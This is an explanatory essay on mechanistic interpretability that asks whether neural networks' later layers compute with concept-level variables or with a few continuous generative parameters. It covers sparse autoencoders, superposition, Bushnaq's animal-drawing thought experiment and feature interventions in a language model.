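# Concepts or Generative Parameters: What the Later Layers of Neural Networks Compute With

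## What it means for a network to compute with a variable

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by matching its parts to steps of an algorithm that a person can follow. Researchers disagree about what those steps operate on. A network that deals with animals might hold an internal quantity for each kind of animal, or it might hold only a few quantities, such as size and furriness, and none for the kinds themselves. Stating the disagreement precisely requires terms for what a network holds at a given moment and for what the rest of the network does with it.

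### Activations and readout directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers fixed by training), adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The most common such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's *activation* at a given layer is the list of numbers it holds there while processing one input. If the list has $n$ entries, the activation is a vector $a$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and different inputs generally give different points.

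Most language models are transformers, whose layers add to the activation instead of replacing it. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the *residual stream*. Attention blocks move information between positions, MLP blocks (banks of neurons) transform the vector at a single position, and both add their results to the stream. Whatever layer 5 adds is therefore still in the sum at layer 20, mixed with everything else, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

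A neuron in layer 20 can nevertheless pick one quantity out of the mixture. It has a weight for each entry of the activation, and it computes

$$r \cdot a = r_1a_1 + r_2a_2 + \dots + r_na_n.$$

Geometrically, this projects the activation onto the direction $r$ and scales the result by the length of $r$. Any part of $a$ that is perpendicular to $r$ drops out. For example, a neuron with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ receives 3 from both the activation $(2, 1, 5)$ and the activation $(0, 3, 9)$. A neighbouring neuron with weights $(1, -1, 0)$ receives 1 from the first activation and −3 from the second. The vector $r$ is a *readout direction*, and "reading" means only this multiplication. In the simplest case, a network computes with a variable when later weights read its value through such a projection and the output depends on what they read. The *downstream computation* is what the layers after a given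 point do with the activation they receive.

### Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

Researchers usually call an internal variable a *feature*, but they use the word loosely. LawrenceC, a former interpretability researcher, distinguishes its uses in *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* (2026). When asked for a definition, people say that features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm. In practice, they mean salient properties of the input that the network represents and that a researcher can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Theoretical papers often just assume that features exist. A property can easily be a feature in the practical sense without being a primitive of the algorithm.

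The *linear representation* hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak version, that some or many features have their own directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all do. The essay treats the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative, because finding directions for some features, however many, doesn't show what else a network does.

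A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data with sparse features (features that are zero on most inputs) and studied when the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. They call this *superposition*, and it causes what they call "interference". For example, three features can have unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readouts (dot products with each direction) are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half their true strength. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once.

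Under superposition a single neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things, so researchers look for the underlying directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activations of the one under study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write each activation as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

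$$a \approx \hat a = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(a)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$, and $f_i(a)$, which is never negative, is how strongly that entry is active. An encoder computes the strengths with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training then minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(a)| .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Researchers would like to minimise *L0*, the number of entries active on a given input. But *L0* changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, which is why the penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead.

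The *dictionary size* $m$ is separate from L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Even the largest of these dictionaries may have only a few entries active on any one input.

Neither term of the objective refers to anything that happens after the layer. Bricken and colleagues point this out, and because training ignored the downstream effects of each direction, they could use those effects afterwards to check the features. They stay agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. However, the recurrence of similar features in different models inclined them to think that features exist beyond the individual model.

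### Few entries active, or few variables in all

In December 2023 the forum LessWrong published a dialogue between researchers titled *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One commenter, John Wentworth, complained that the field was looking for the wrong thing. He wrote that the gold standard would be a fairly small set of variables that determines some other variables almost without error. Another commenter answered that sparse autoencoders were meant to provide such a set, since they leave only a few entries active on each input. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, replied that sparse autoencoders come close to doing the opposite.

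A *low-dimensional summary* of an activation with $n$ entries is a fixed set of $d$ variables, with $d$ smaller than $n$, that is enough to recover the layer's relevant information. "Relevant" can be taken to mean whatever the downstream computation depends on. The more important requirement is that the set is fixed, so the same $d$ variables have to serve for every input. A sparse dictionary instead uses a different small subset of variables for each input, chosen from a set that is usually larger than $n$.

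Suppose a network draws rectangles in ten possible widths and ten possible heights. The drawing layers need only two variables, width and height, and both are active on every input. A researcher could also describe the activations with a dictionary of a hundred entries, one per rectangle, with only one entry active at a time. The dictionary has a lower L0, 1 instead of 2, but uses 100 variables in total instead of 2. The two descriptions also give different accounts of how the network works. The part that places the right-hand edge depends only on width, so in the two-variable description it has one connection. In the dictionary description it has a connection to each of the hundred entries, and only the pattern of connection strengths shows that ten of those entries share a width.

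One could shorten the second description by recording only which entry is active, as a single number from 1 to 100. Bushnaq anticipated this and wrote that it amounts to undoing the autoencoder's work and then applying some other compression.

None of this shows that every network has a small fixed summary. The opposing commenter thought that models using superposition unavoidably have many variables. If a layer does serve thousands of unrelated purposes, a few at a time, its computation may be compact only in the sense that few variables are active at once. Bushnaq doubted that superposition was a sound concept.

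### Present, extractable, used

People arguing about the inside of a network often fail to distinguish between what information is present in an activation, what a particular method can extract from it, and what later layers use.

Structure can be present in a network's activations without the network computing with it. In January 2025, Bushnaq and co-authors at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described a hypothetical model that computes some function of two inputs, with data points that all happen to fall on one intricate curve in the plane. The trained weights treat the two inputs as unrelated. Anyone who plots the activations will see the curve, or a bent version of it, and may well think it important, but the model does not use it in any computation. Real data contain far more regularities of the world that produced them than a finite network could exploit. Activations are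 transformations of the data, so much of that unused structure appears in them too.

The features extracted from a network depend on the extraction method as well as on the network. Bricken and colleagues worried that more powerful dictionary learning algorithms might recover features that the network could not access. They preferred the sparse autoencoder partly because its encoder resembles an MLP layer and should have about the same power. This resemblance is only a weak guarantee that the network can access the features, however. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for dictionaries with directions or activation patterns constrained to random values, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

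Whether a network uses a variable depends on its weights. In another of the examples from Apollo Research, a layer of ten neurons takes in a number $x$, and a row of ten output weights combines the neurons' values into an approximation of $x^2$. That row is the layer's only readout direction, and the activation can move in the nine directions perpendicular to it without affecting the output. The activations alone don't identify the readout direction. A commenter tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and got a second component that came fairly close to $x^2$, but did not think it an especially helpful interpretation of the network. As another commenter pointed out, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation gives the right direction immediately, because it contains the output weights.

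In a network this small, a researcher need only look at the output weights, so Bushnaq and his co-authors scale the case up to a hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons. The layer computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. The ten-dimensional regions overlap, and in each region perhaps a single direction matters downstream. A dictionary trained on these activations would probably return directions that cluster around the right regions but miss the directions used downstream. Many of the returned directions would still look meaningful when a researcher inspected the inputs that activate them most. This constructed case shows that a dictionary can look good and still miss the directions a network uses, but it does not show how often real networks are like it.

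### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research distinguishes *features of the activations* from *features of the model*. Features of the activations help explain the statistical pattern of the activations at a layer. One way to make this precise is to look for the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables along which the network's computations are structured. To find them, one would look for the decomposition that gives the whole model the simplest causal graph. Each feature is a node in this graph, and an edge links an earlier feature to a later one that it helps compute. The simplest graph has the fewest edges and separates into modules that do different jobs.

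The two criteria can give different answers for the same activations. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape independently. A *factored code* has entries for blue, red, square and circle, two of which are active on each input. A *composed code* has one entry per combination, such as "blue square", and only one is active. Both need four entries, so the sparsity penalty favours the composed code, although the model's own variables are colour and shape. With three colours and three shapes, the case considered in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the composed code needs nine entries and the factored code six. A tight limit on dictionary size then favours the factored code, but neither the limit nor the sparsity penalty depends on what the later layers read.

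LawrenceC raises a problem with the definition of features of the model, which is that a network may not implement any single clean algorithm. As far as he knows, the only features anyone can definitively claim are true computational primitives come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. Nobody can yet produce the simplest causal graph for a large network, so for now it is a goal and can't be used to settle disputes. One commenter on the Apollo post thought its conclusion too gloomy, because a layer's activation contains all the information the model needs for its prediction and so is still a very good place to start looking. This is a fair defence of studying activations, but it doesn't show which of the information in them the network uses.

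Suppose a researcher can tell from the activation at some layer that the input concerned a giraffe. The later layers may read a *concept-level variable*, one that stands for "giraffe" itself. Or they may read only *generative parameters*, a few continuous quantities such as size and tail length that together determine the output, so that "giraffe" is just the researcher's name for one region of their possible values. Both accounts fit the same activations, but they lead to different expectations about how the network works and what it will do with an animal that was not in its training data. This version of the question comes from the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, where Bushnaq used an imaginary network that draws animals to support his objection to sparse autoencoders.

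## The case for a few continuous parameters

### The animal-drawing network

Bushnaq came up with his example to answer a question from Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher. Nanda asked how he would interpret an SAE with sixteen times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, where half of the entries are interpretable. Such a layer seems to hold eight times as many meaningful directions as it has dimensions, which Nanda considered clear evidence of superposition.

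Replying in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Bushnaq imagined a transformer that draws animals in response to requests such as "draw me a giraffe". The first thirty layers interpret the request and output fifty scalars (single numbers), such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers using only geometry. For instance, one step might turn the tail length into the end point of a curve, in the same way for a giraffe as for a mouse.

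A researcher who knows none of this might train an SAE on the residual stream in the last thirty layers, using requests for many different animals. Bushnaq guessed that the dictionary entries might correspond to kinds of animal, such as giraffes and elephants. There could be far more than fifty of these entries, and more than the residual stream has dimensions. With a larger dictionary, narrower entries such as "fat giraffe" would appear. The researcher might conclude that the model packs a much bigger network, with a variable for every animal, into a small space. Bushnaq called this "kind of true in a certain sense if you squint, but pretty misleading", because the later layers work only with the current settings of furriness, tail length and the other parameters.

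The two accounts predict different things about new animals. If a researcher overwrote the fifty scalars with values that suit a unicorn, Bushnaq's network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none and its first thirty layers could not produce those values from any request. A network that worked like a lookup table, with one item per animal, would have no unicorn item to switch on.

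### The argument step by step

The reasoning can be set out as five statements:

1. The drawing depends on the request only through the fifty scalars.
2. The later layers compute shapes from the scalars and never compute a variable for a kind of animal.
3. An SAE trained on the later layers' activations would still have entries that are each active on one kind of animal.
4. So an SAE can have an interpretable entry for something that the later layers do not use as a variable.
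5. Algorithms that generalise well use variables like the fifty scalars, so real networks probably work more like this one than like a list of animals.

Bushnaq stipulates statements 1 and 2. Statement 3 is a prediction about SAEs, which he marked as a guess. Statement 4 follows from the first three. Statement 5 is a claim about real networks, and someone can reject it while accepting the others.

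The two stipulations, that everything passes through fifty scalars and that the later layers use only geometry, are independent. Suppose a neuron in layer 35 responds to a combination of great height, a long neck and short fur, and later layers use its output to add a patterned coat. The fifty scalars would still determine the whole picture, so the first stipulation would hold. But the network would have a variable for the concept "giraffe" in its drawing half, which the second rules out.

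Whether the later layers can draw a unicorn also depends more on the geometry than on the number of scalars. Later layers with fifty inputs could have learned a separate routine for each region of settings that occurs in training, and they might return a mangled horse for unicorn settings. They can draw the unicorn only if their rule for each attribute still works when the attribute occurs in a new combination. The fifty scalars must also be able to represent the animal. Horn length and horn position may be among them if the training data included goats and rhinoceroses, but if no animal in the data had a horn, any setting of the scalars may fail to produce one. Bushnaq's prediction is therefore about new combinations of familiar attributes, and researchers have since tested such combinations on real image generators.

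### Would a dictionary list the animals?

The sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect that it would. A dictionary with one entry per animal has an L0 of 1, while one with an entry per attribute has an L0 of 50, because every animal has some size, some furriness and so on. Training penalises the sum of the strengths instead of L0, which makes the gap smaller. Suppose the fifty attributes have perpendicular directions of length 1, and an animal has each of them at strength 1. The strengths of the attribute entries then sum to 50, while a single entry pointing straight at the animal reconstructs the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.1. The penalty is about seven times lower for the animal entry, which is still a strong incentive to use one entry per animal.

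But the attribute code has a much larger range. If each attribute has only three distinguishable levels, such as short, medium and long, the fifty attributes distinguish $3^{50}$ settings, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. No dictionary could have an entry for each setting, and an SAE doesn't need one, because its training objective only requires it to reconstruct the activations that occur in its data. If those come from a thousand kinds of animal, a thousand entries can reconstruct them fairly well.

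They miss the variation within each kind. An entry for giraffes can reconstruct a typical giraffe at various strengths, but it leaves an error for every giraffe that is unusually fat or short-tailed. Adding an entry for fat giraffes reduces that error and still leaves few entries active at once, which would explain why narrower entries appear as the dictionary grows. One commenter replied to Bushnaq that real models do many unrelated tasks, which compete for space in the dictionary.

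In the later paper *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points on a circle. A circle is a simple manifold, a curved, low-dimensional surface on which the values of a continuous variable lie, in this case the angle. Four dictionary entries, one for each direction along two axes, are enough to reconstruct every point. But dictionaries with 8 and 24 entries reached a slightly lower total loss by covering the circle with shorter and shorter arcs, one per entry. The loss kept falling until dozens of entries covered the circle. As Bushnaq predicted, the SAE splits a single continuous variable into a list of narrow ranges, and the list gets longer as the dictionary grows.

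The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs then did not divide the circle into arcs, and the loss stopped improving early. This is probably because an entry switches on when the activation's projection onto some direction exceeds a threshold. If all points are equally far from the centre, a high threshold picks out a narrow arc. If the distances vary, the same threshold includes a wide arc of distant points and excludes the near ones. Whether the fifty scalars behave like the first circle or the second therefore depends partly on how much the activation's length varies between animals, which the thought experiment does not specify.

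Michaud and colleagues also could not establish which case is typical of real networks. The answer matters a lot, because in one of their simulations a dictionary with 100 million entries used so many of them on a single common manifold that it found only 3 million features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that in practice SAEs often cover a manifold with scattered entries, each of which detects a small part of it. That supports Bushnaq's guess for continuous variables in general, but not for the specific case of one entry per animal.

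Some evidence suggests that broad entries, such as "giraffe", can remain when a larger dictionary adds narrower ones, such as "fat giraffe". Interpretability researchers have commonly thought that broad entries split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary. In three hierarchies, including one of species, the SAEs recovered both the broad and the narrow levels best at one of the two largest sizes. Some broad entries faded at middle sizes and then came back.

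Bushnaq said only that narrower entries would start to appear, so these results don't contradict him. They do count against the stronger claim that entries are arbitrary slices of the data that shift whenever the dictionary changes size. To explain the stability, Peng and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large stock. Larger dictionaries would then recover more of the stock, starting with the most common features. Their theory assumes that there are more features than dimensions and that few are active at a time, so it doesn't cover a layer with fifty scalars that are always in use. The experiment also cannot show what later layers use, because the embedding is the model's final output.

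### Composed and factored codes

The composed code for coloured shapes, which has an entry for each combination such as "blue square", is sparser than the factored code only because each input has one colour and one shape. Apollo Research points out that this ordering can reverse. If an input has $k$ active colours and $k$ active shapes, the factored code has $2k$ active entries, while the composed code has $k^2$, one for each pairing of an active colour with an active shape.

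| Active colours and active shapes (number of each) | Active entries, composed code | Active entries, factored code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

If there are nine possible colours and nine possible shapes, with three of each active, the composed code needs 81 entries and the factored code needs 18. A well-tuned SAE would learn the factored code because it is sparser and smaller.

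Which code is sparser therefore depends on how many items are displayed, even if the network always reads colour and shape separately. Apollo Research also notes that a model might use all 81 pairs because they suit its downstream computation better, even though 18 entries describe its activations more sparsely.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, had already given an example of a computation that suits pairs. A later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. In a composed code, the neuron can do this by putting positive weights on the two pairs it should fire for. In a factored code, a single neuron cannot do it. Let its weights for black, white, circle and triangle be $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$. The inputs it should fire for give it $b + c$ and $w + t$, and the inputs it should ignore give it $b + t$ and $w + c$. The first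 two values have the same sum as the last two, so the first two can't both lie above a threshold while the last two lie below it. A network whose later layers often need such distinctions has a reason to represent particular combinations.

Olah also describes the mistake of assuming that a network has a feature for whatever a linear probe (a readout direction that a researcher trains to detect some property) can detect. In a code with one neuron per coloured shape, a probe can easily detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red squares, red circles and so on, but it would be odd to say that this code has a feature for red. So a successful probe for size would be weak evidence that the network computes with size, just as an entry for giraffes is weak evidence that it computes with giraffes.

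Features that combine freely need many neurons, a point from the same note that bears on Nanda's question. A network with $m$ binary neurons can store only $m$ features that may occur in any combination. If the items never combine, the number it can store grows exponentially with $m$, so four neurons can label sixteen unrelated items, although later layers then need a nonlinear step to tell them apart. Superposition depends on combinations being rare. Bushnaq's fifty attributes combine freely, so they need fifty dimensions of their own, and a residual stream is usually far wider than that. The drawing half of his network needs no superposition, but a researcher counting interpretable SAE entries would infer a lot of it.

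Peng and colleagues explain when an SAE should prefer the attributes by comparing the problem to designing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day could coin the word "sidewalktree", which would save words until they needed to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words are more useful when the things occur separately. The uniqueness theorem in their paper requires that every combination of atomic features, up to the number that can be active at once, occurs somewhere in the data. The coloured shapes fail that condition because no input in the basic example is both blue and red, and the composed code is indeed sparser. Real animals are even further from meeting it. A giraffe's neck never appears on a mouse, so training on such data does little to make an SAE separate neck length from the rest of the giraffe, even if the drawing layers treat it separately.

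### Trees, bushes and houses

Bushnaq gave a second example for networks that take in images. Nearly all of the exponentially many possible pixel grids look like static. Real images are built from a limited stock of recurring things, such as brown branchy structures of many kinds, and each image contains only a few things from that stock. Bushnaq called these things "sparse generators" of the data. He supposed that a network compresses them into a small number of variables, such as one that tracks how tree-like the input is.

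Suppose the network has only two variables, tree-likeness and size. Every object is a point on a plane. A fir is high in both, a house is low in tree-likeness and high in size, and a bush is middling in tree-likeness and low in size. An SAE trained on these activations may return entries for "fir", "house" and "bush". With a bigger dictionary, "bush" may split into "checkerberry bush" and "honeyberry bush", because the two plants differ in size. The entries are real regularities in the images that a person would recognise, but the network's variables are only the two coordinates.

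Two dimensions are too few for a real network. These coordinates can't separate a bus from a house, because both are large and unlike a tree. Each distinction that matters for the task needs either another variable or a finer use of the existing ones, and the example gives no reason to expect the number of variables to stay small in a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object.

The example shows that Bushnaq thinks a network's variables can be ordinary human concepts, since he treats "tree" as one of them. He expects human thinking to work in much the same way, with abstractions that summarise the many particular things people encounter. He objects that SAEs return the particular things instead of the abstractions. A network could have a concept of a tree that applies by degrees, and no concept of a bush.

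He went further and argued that the network probably does not use "bush" as a variable, because if it did, "bush" would not be sparse relative to the layer's other summary variables and the SAE would not have found it. This is too strong. The toy networks in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition had to reproduce each sparse feature separately at the output, so those features were both sparse and used. A network may therefore use an entry that an SAE finds, but the SAE finding it isn't sufficient evidence that the network does.

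### Why summary variables should combine freely

Bushnaq's general reason for expecting a few continuous parameters is that good descriptions elsewhere work this way. Temperature and volume, for example, are useful variables for describing a gas. For a fixed amount of gas, any temperature can occur with any volume, and knowing one does not help anyone guess the other, so two numbers cover a large range of states. Such variables are compositional but not sparse, because a gas always has both. An SAE's objective penalises this lack of sparsity, which is why Bushnaq considers SAE dictionaries "almost custom-selected" to leave such variables out.

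He adds that sparse variables have high mutual information, meaning that knowing some of them reveals a lot about the others, so a network can save space by compressing them. How far this holds depends on the measure. If a thousand equally common animals have one entry each, and exactly one entry is active on any input, then any 999 of the entries determine the last, so in that sense the set is redundant. But the overlap is modest when measured in bits. The entries would carry about 11.4 bits in total if they were independent, and they actually carry $\log_2 1000$, or about 10. The more persuasive reason to compress them is that it saves connections, as with the rectangles. A step that draws a tail needs one connection if it reads tail length, but a thousand if it reads the animal entries.

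The analogy with the gas is also imperfect because size, leg thickness and neck length are correlated across real animals, whereas temperature and volume can vary independently. Knowing that an animal is a giraffe is enough to fill in most of the fifty values. A variable for "giraffe" may therefore be useful to a network, at least in the layers that determine what to draw.

John Wentworth's demand for a small set of determining variables rests on a similar view of science. In the same comment thread, he argued that billions of variables could influence any outcome, but that in many fields, knowing the values of a few control variables is usually enough to make the rest irrelevant. Statisticians say that the control variables *screen off* the rest. In the animal-drawing network, the fifty scalars screen off the request from the picture, so a researcher who knows them learns nothing more about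 the picture from the wording of the request. Wentworth values such findings even without a full account of the mechanism, because each one rules out many other influences. A finding has to be precise to do that, and he thought accounting for 99% of a model's performance was a reasonable everyday standard.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) uses the ideal gas to show why small summaries exist. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities. Soon only three quantities, which stay constant, can help to predict the gas's later motion: its total energy, number of particles and volume. This is as true for a superintelligent observer as for a human one, because it follows from the physics of the gas. If the rest of the world is similar, networks trained on it should tend to arrive at the same summaries.

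This supports Bushnaq's objection to SAEs better than it supports his claim about animals. If all members of each species in the data looked alike, a single variable with one value per species would screen off the request from the picture as well as the fifty scalars do, and it would be a concept-level variable. Wentworth uses the same mathematics to pick out both clusters and quantities such as energy. He also lists how a system will represent the information it has to pass on as an unsolved problem. A network could replace its fifty scalars with fifty mixtures of them that screen off the request just as well, as long as no information was lost. A researcher has to look at what the later layers read to learn that furriness is a variable and that some mixture of furriness and tail length is not.

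Researchers also disagree about whether small, precise summaries exist in real networks. Rohin Shah, another commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, said that with existing methods, accounting for 99% of a model's performance on a task requires including a large fraction of the model. He suspected that the models really are that messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. Bushnaq's evidence for small summaries was that engineers can speed models up by replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations, which read fewer directions than the activation has dimensions. Nanda thought that this works because of superposition. Even if a layer needs fewer directions than its activation has dimensions, it may still need thousands, so the success of these approximations does not show that fifty are enough.

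Wentworth would rather look for these summaries in networks trained on images or video than in language models, because he ultimately wants to understand patterns in the physical world, and text is already a human description of that world. A researcher who finds a relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model still has to work out how it relates to actual humans and dogs. In an image generator, the researcher has to start from the lower-level patterns that make up a human or a dog, and Wentworth thinks those are worth learning about anyway. Other researchers objected that images are messier, since a grid of pixels shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle in one light, whereas text already separates out useful concepts. Wentworth answered that how those concepts get separated out is the main thing that needs explaining.

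In late 2023 and early 2024, he and a collaborator spent three to four months on an image editor that would let users change such summary variables inside an image generator. By his account, it did not work very well. They had deliberately tried the easiest and crudest version at each step, so the failure is weak evidence about what image generators contain. Even success would have left open whether other kinds of networks use generative parameters, because drawing is an unusually favourable case for them. An image generator must somehow determine sizes, angles and lengths, but it is less clear what the equivalents would be for a network that answers questions about tax law.

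### One possible network

The thought experiment shows that a certain kind of network is possible, so a researcher who finds an SAE entry that is active on giraffes cannot conclude from this alone that the later layers compute with a variable for "giraffe". Finding more interpretable entries than the layer has dimensions also doesn't prove that the layer holds that many of the network's own variables. This argument assumes that an SAE would behave as Bushnaq guessed on at least some networks of this type, which the experiments on circles make credible. Other commenters had trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which tests whether the entries reflect anything the network learned. But a network can learn to separate giraffes from elephants without any later layer using that distinction as a variable.

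The animal-drawing example does not show how often real networks resemble the one it describes. Bushnaq chose a network with a single job and a clean division between understanding the request and drawing the picture, and he stipulated that its later layers use only geometry. He thinks trained networks are similar because compositional variables are useful in physics and because of a conjecture about human thought, but neither reason comes from measuring a network. These reasons make generative parameters a reasonable hypothesis for a system whose output varies continuously along many dimensions. They are much weaker for a system whose response depends on recognizing a giraffe as a giraffe, such as naming it or recalling where it lives.

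## The case for concept-level variables

### Facts that do not follow from attributes

The drawing half of Bushnaq's network doesn't need a variable for the kind of animal, because every part of the picture depends on size, furriness and similar attributes. But many facts about animals don't depend on such attributes. For example, nobody could work out from the animals' measurements that the elephant is the emblem of the US Republican Party and the donkey that of the Democratic Party.

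Suppose a layer holds only size and furriness, on made-up scales, and the later layers have to name the party.

| Animal | Size | Furriness | Emblem of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 2 | 8 | none |
| Donkey | 4 | 5 | Democratic Party |
| Horse | 6 | 2 | none |
| Elephant | 10 | 1 | Republican Party |

No single readout direction picks out the donkey. It lies exactly halfway between the sheep and the horse on both scales, so any weighted sum of size and furriness gives it the average of their two values. If the sheep and the horse both get 0, so does the donkey. Three ReLU neurons that read the size $s$ can do better:

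$$D = \text{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-4) + \text{ReLU}(s-6).$$

$D$ is 2 for the donkey and 0 for the other three animals. One more neuron, $E = \text{ReLU}(s-8)$, is 2 for the elephant and 0 for the rest. The output layer can then promote "Democratic" in proportion to $D$ and "Republican" in proportion to $E$.

So a network can compute the emblem from continuous parameters, but only by constructing $D$ and $E$. Each is a concept-level variable, because it is positive for one kind of animal and zero for the others, and the output depends on it. The function also has to be very uneven. A mule of size 5 gets $D = 1$, which contributes half as much to the "Democratic" output as a donkey's $D$ does. Excluding mules requires a narrower bump, and a thousand animals with arbitrary facts attached require a thousand narrow bumps, because knowing a fact about one animal doesn't help predict the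 facts about animals with similar parameters.

Sharing these variables also lets the network build fewer bumps. If it stores twenty arbitrary facts about each of a thousand animals, it can build one bump per animal and connect it to all twenty facts. Without shared variables, it could need as many as 20,000 bumps. Animal variables are therefore more efficient for arbitrary facts, although parameters were more efficient in the drawing task, where one connection from tail length replaced a thousand connections from animals.

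However, this argument doesn't establish where in the network the concept appears. In the example, the layer's activation holds only size and furriness, and the donkey first gets its own variable in $D$, one step later. Language models are often different, since their input may contain the word "elephant" itself.

### What remains of the counting argument

Nanda's question about wide dictionaries was also an argument for many variables. His case would give 8,000 interpretable directions in a layer of 1,000 dimensions. Bushnaq answered with the animal-drawing network, which shows that a dictionary entry can be interpretable even if the network doesn't use it.

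But his answer doesn't show that the 8,000 entries are unused. As Olah noted, a layer can store many more items than it has dimensions if the items never combine. Later neurons with thresholds can then tell the items apart, as in the example above, where size alone was enough to distinguish two animals. Nanda's argument therefore shows only that the 8,000 entries are candidates, some of which later layers may use. Bushnaq's alternative is also incomplete. Fifty drawing parameters could account for any number of animal entries, but not for a language model's entries about grammar or cities, and he listed no parameters that would.

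### What counts as using a concept

Going through the candidates requires a standard for when a network uses a concept. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, took theirs from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Among his conditions are that concepts apply to things in the world, that they are constituents of one another, and that they work as mental causes and effects. Lovering and Pavlick turned the conditions into four tests:

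1. The network's labels depend on the right visible properties.
2. A single fixed detector finds a concept such as "oval" in the activations, including in combinations the detector never saw in training.
3. Removing one constituent concept from an activation leaves the others detectable.
4. Removing a constituent spoils the answers that depend on it and no others.

The tests used five image networks and synthetic pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. The networks labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly and largely passed the second and third tests.

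All five failed the fourth test. Removing layout from the activation should have lowered the final-label classifier's accuracy to one third, the chance rate for three layouts, but accuracy stayed far above that. Removing more directions damaged every concept, including those that should have been left intact.

Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The networks may have represented "dax" as a separate symbol alongside "oval" and "horizontal", with the classifier using only the symbol for the whole. In that case, the classifier would use a composed code even though a probe could also find a factored one. Alternatively, the removal method may have been too weak, since it deleted only linear information and, in the main experiments, only from the network's final representation. Their results could not distinguish between these explanations. In a follow-up across layers, the networks recognised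 constituents before whole classes, but for most networks the detectors' mistakes on individual pictures matched the classifier's only at the last layer.

This was the position in 2022, with the tools of the time. Later work on language models has relied more on replacing a concept than on removing it. Removing a concept can lower accuracy simply by damaging the network's computation, whereas a successful replacement has to produce one particular wrong answer.

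### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answers "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

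To look for intermediate steps, they built a replacement model in which 30 million sparsely active features replace the MLP neurons. They traced which features contributed to which and manually grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

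The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the main test, they took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, switched them on in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements, all of them places that are not US states, worked only at greater strength.

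Another experiment bears on Bushnaq's claim that good variables combine freely. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation from antonym to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", and the language of the answer. For the first two changes, features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. These variables stand for recognisable concepts, and they still combine freely, as temperature and volume do.

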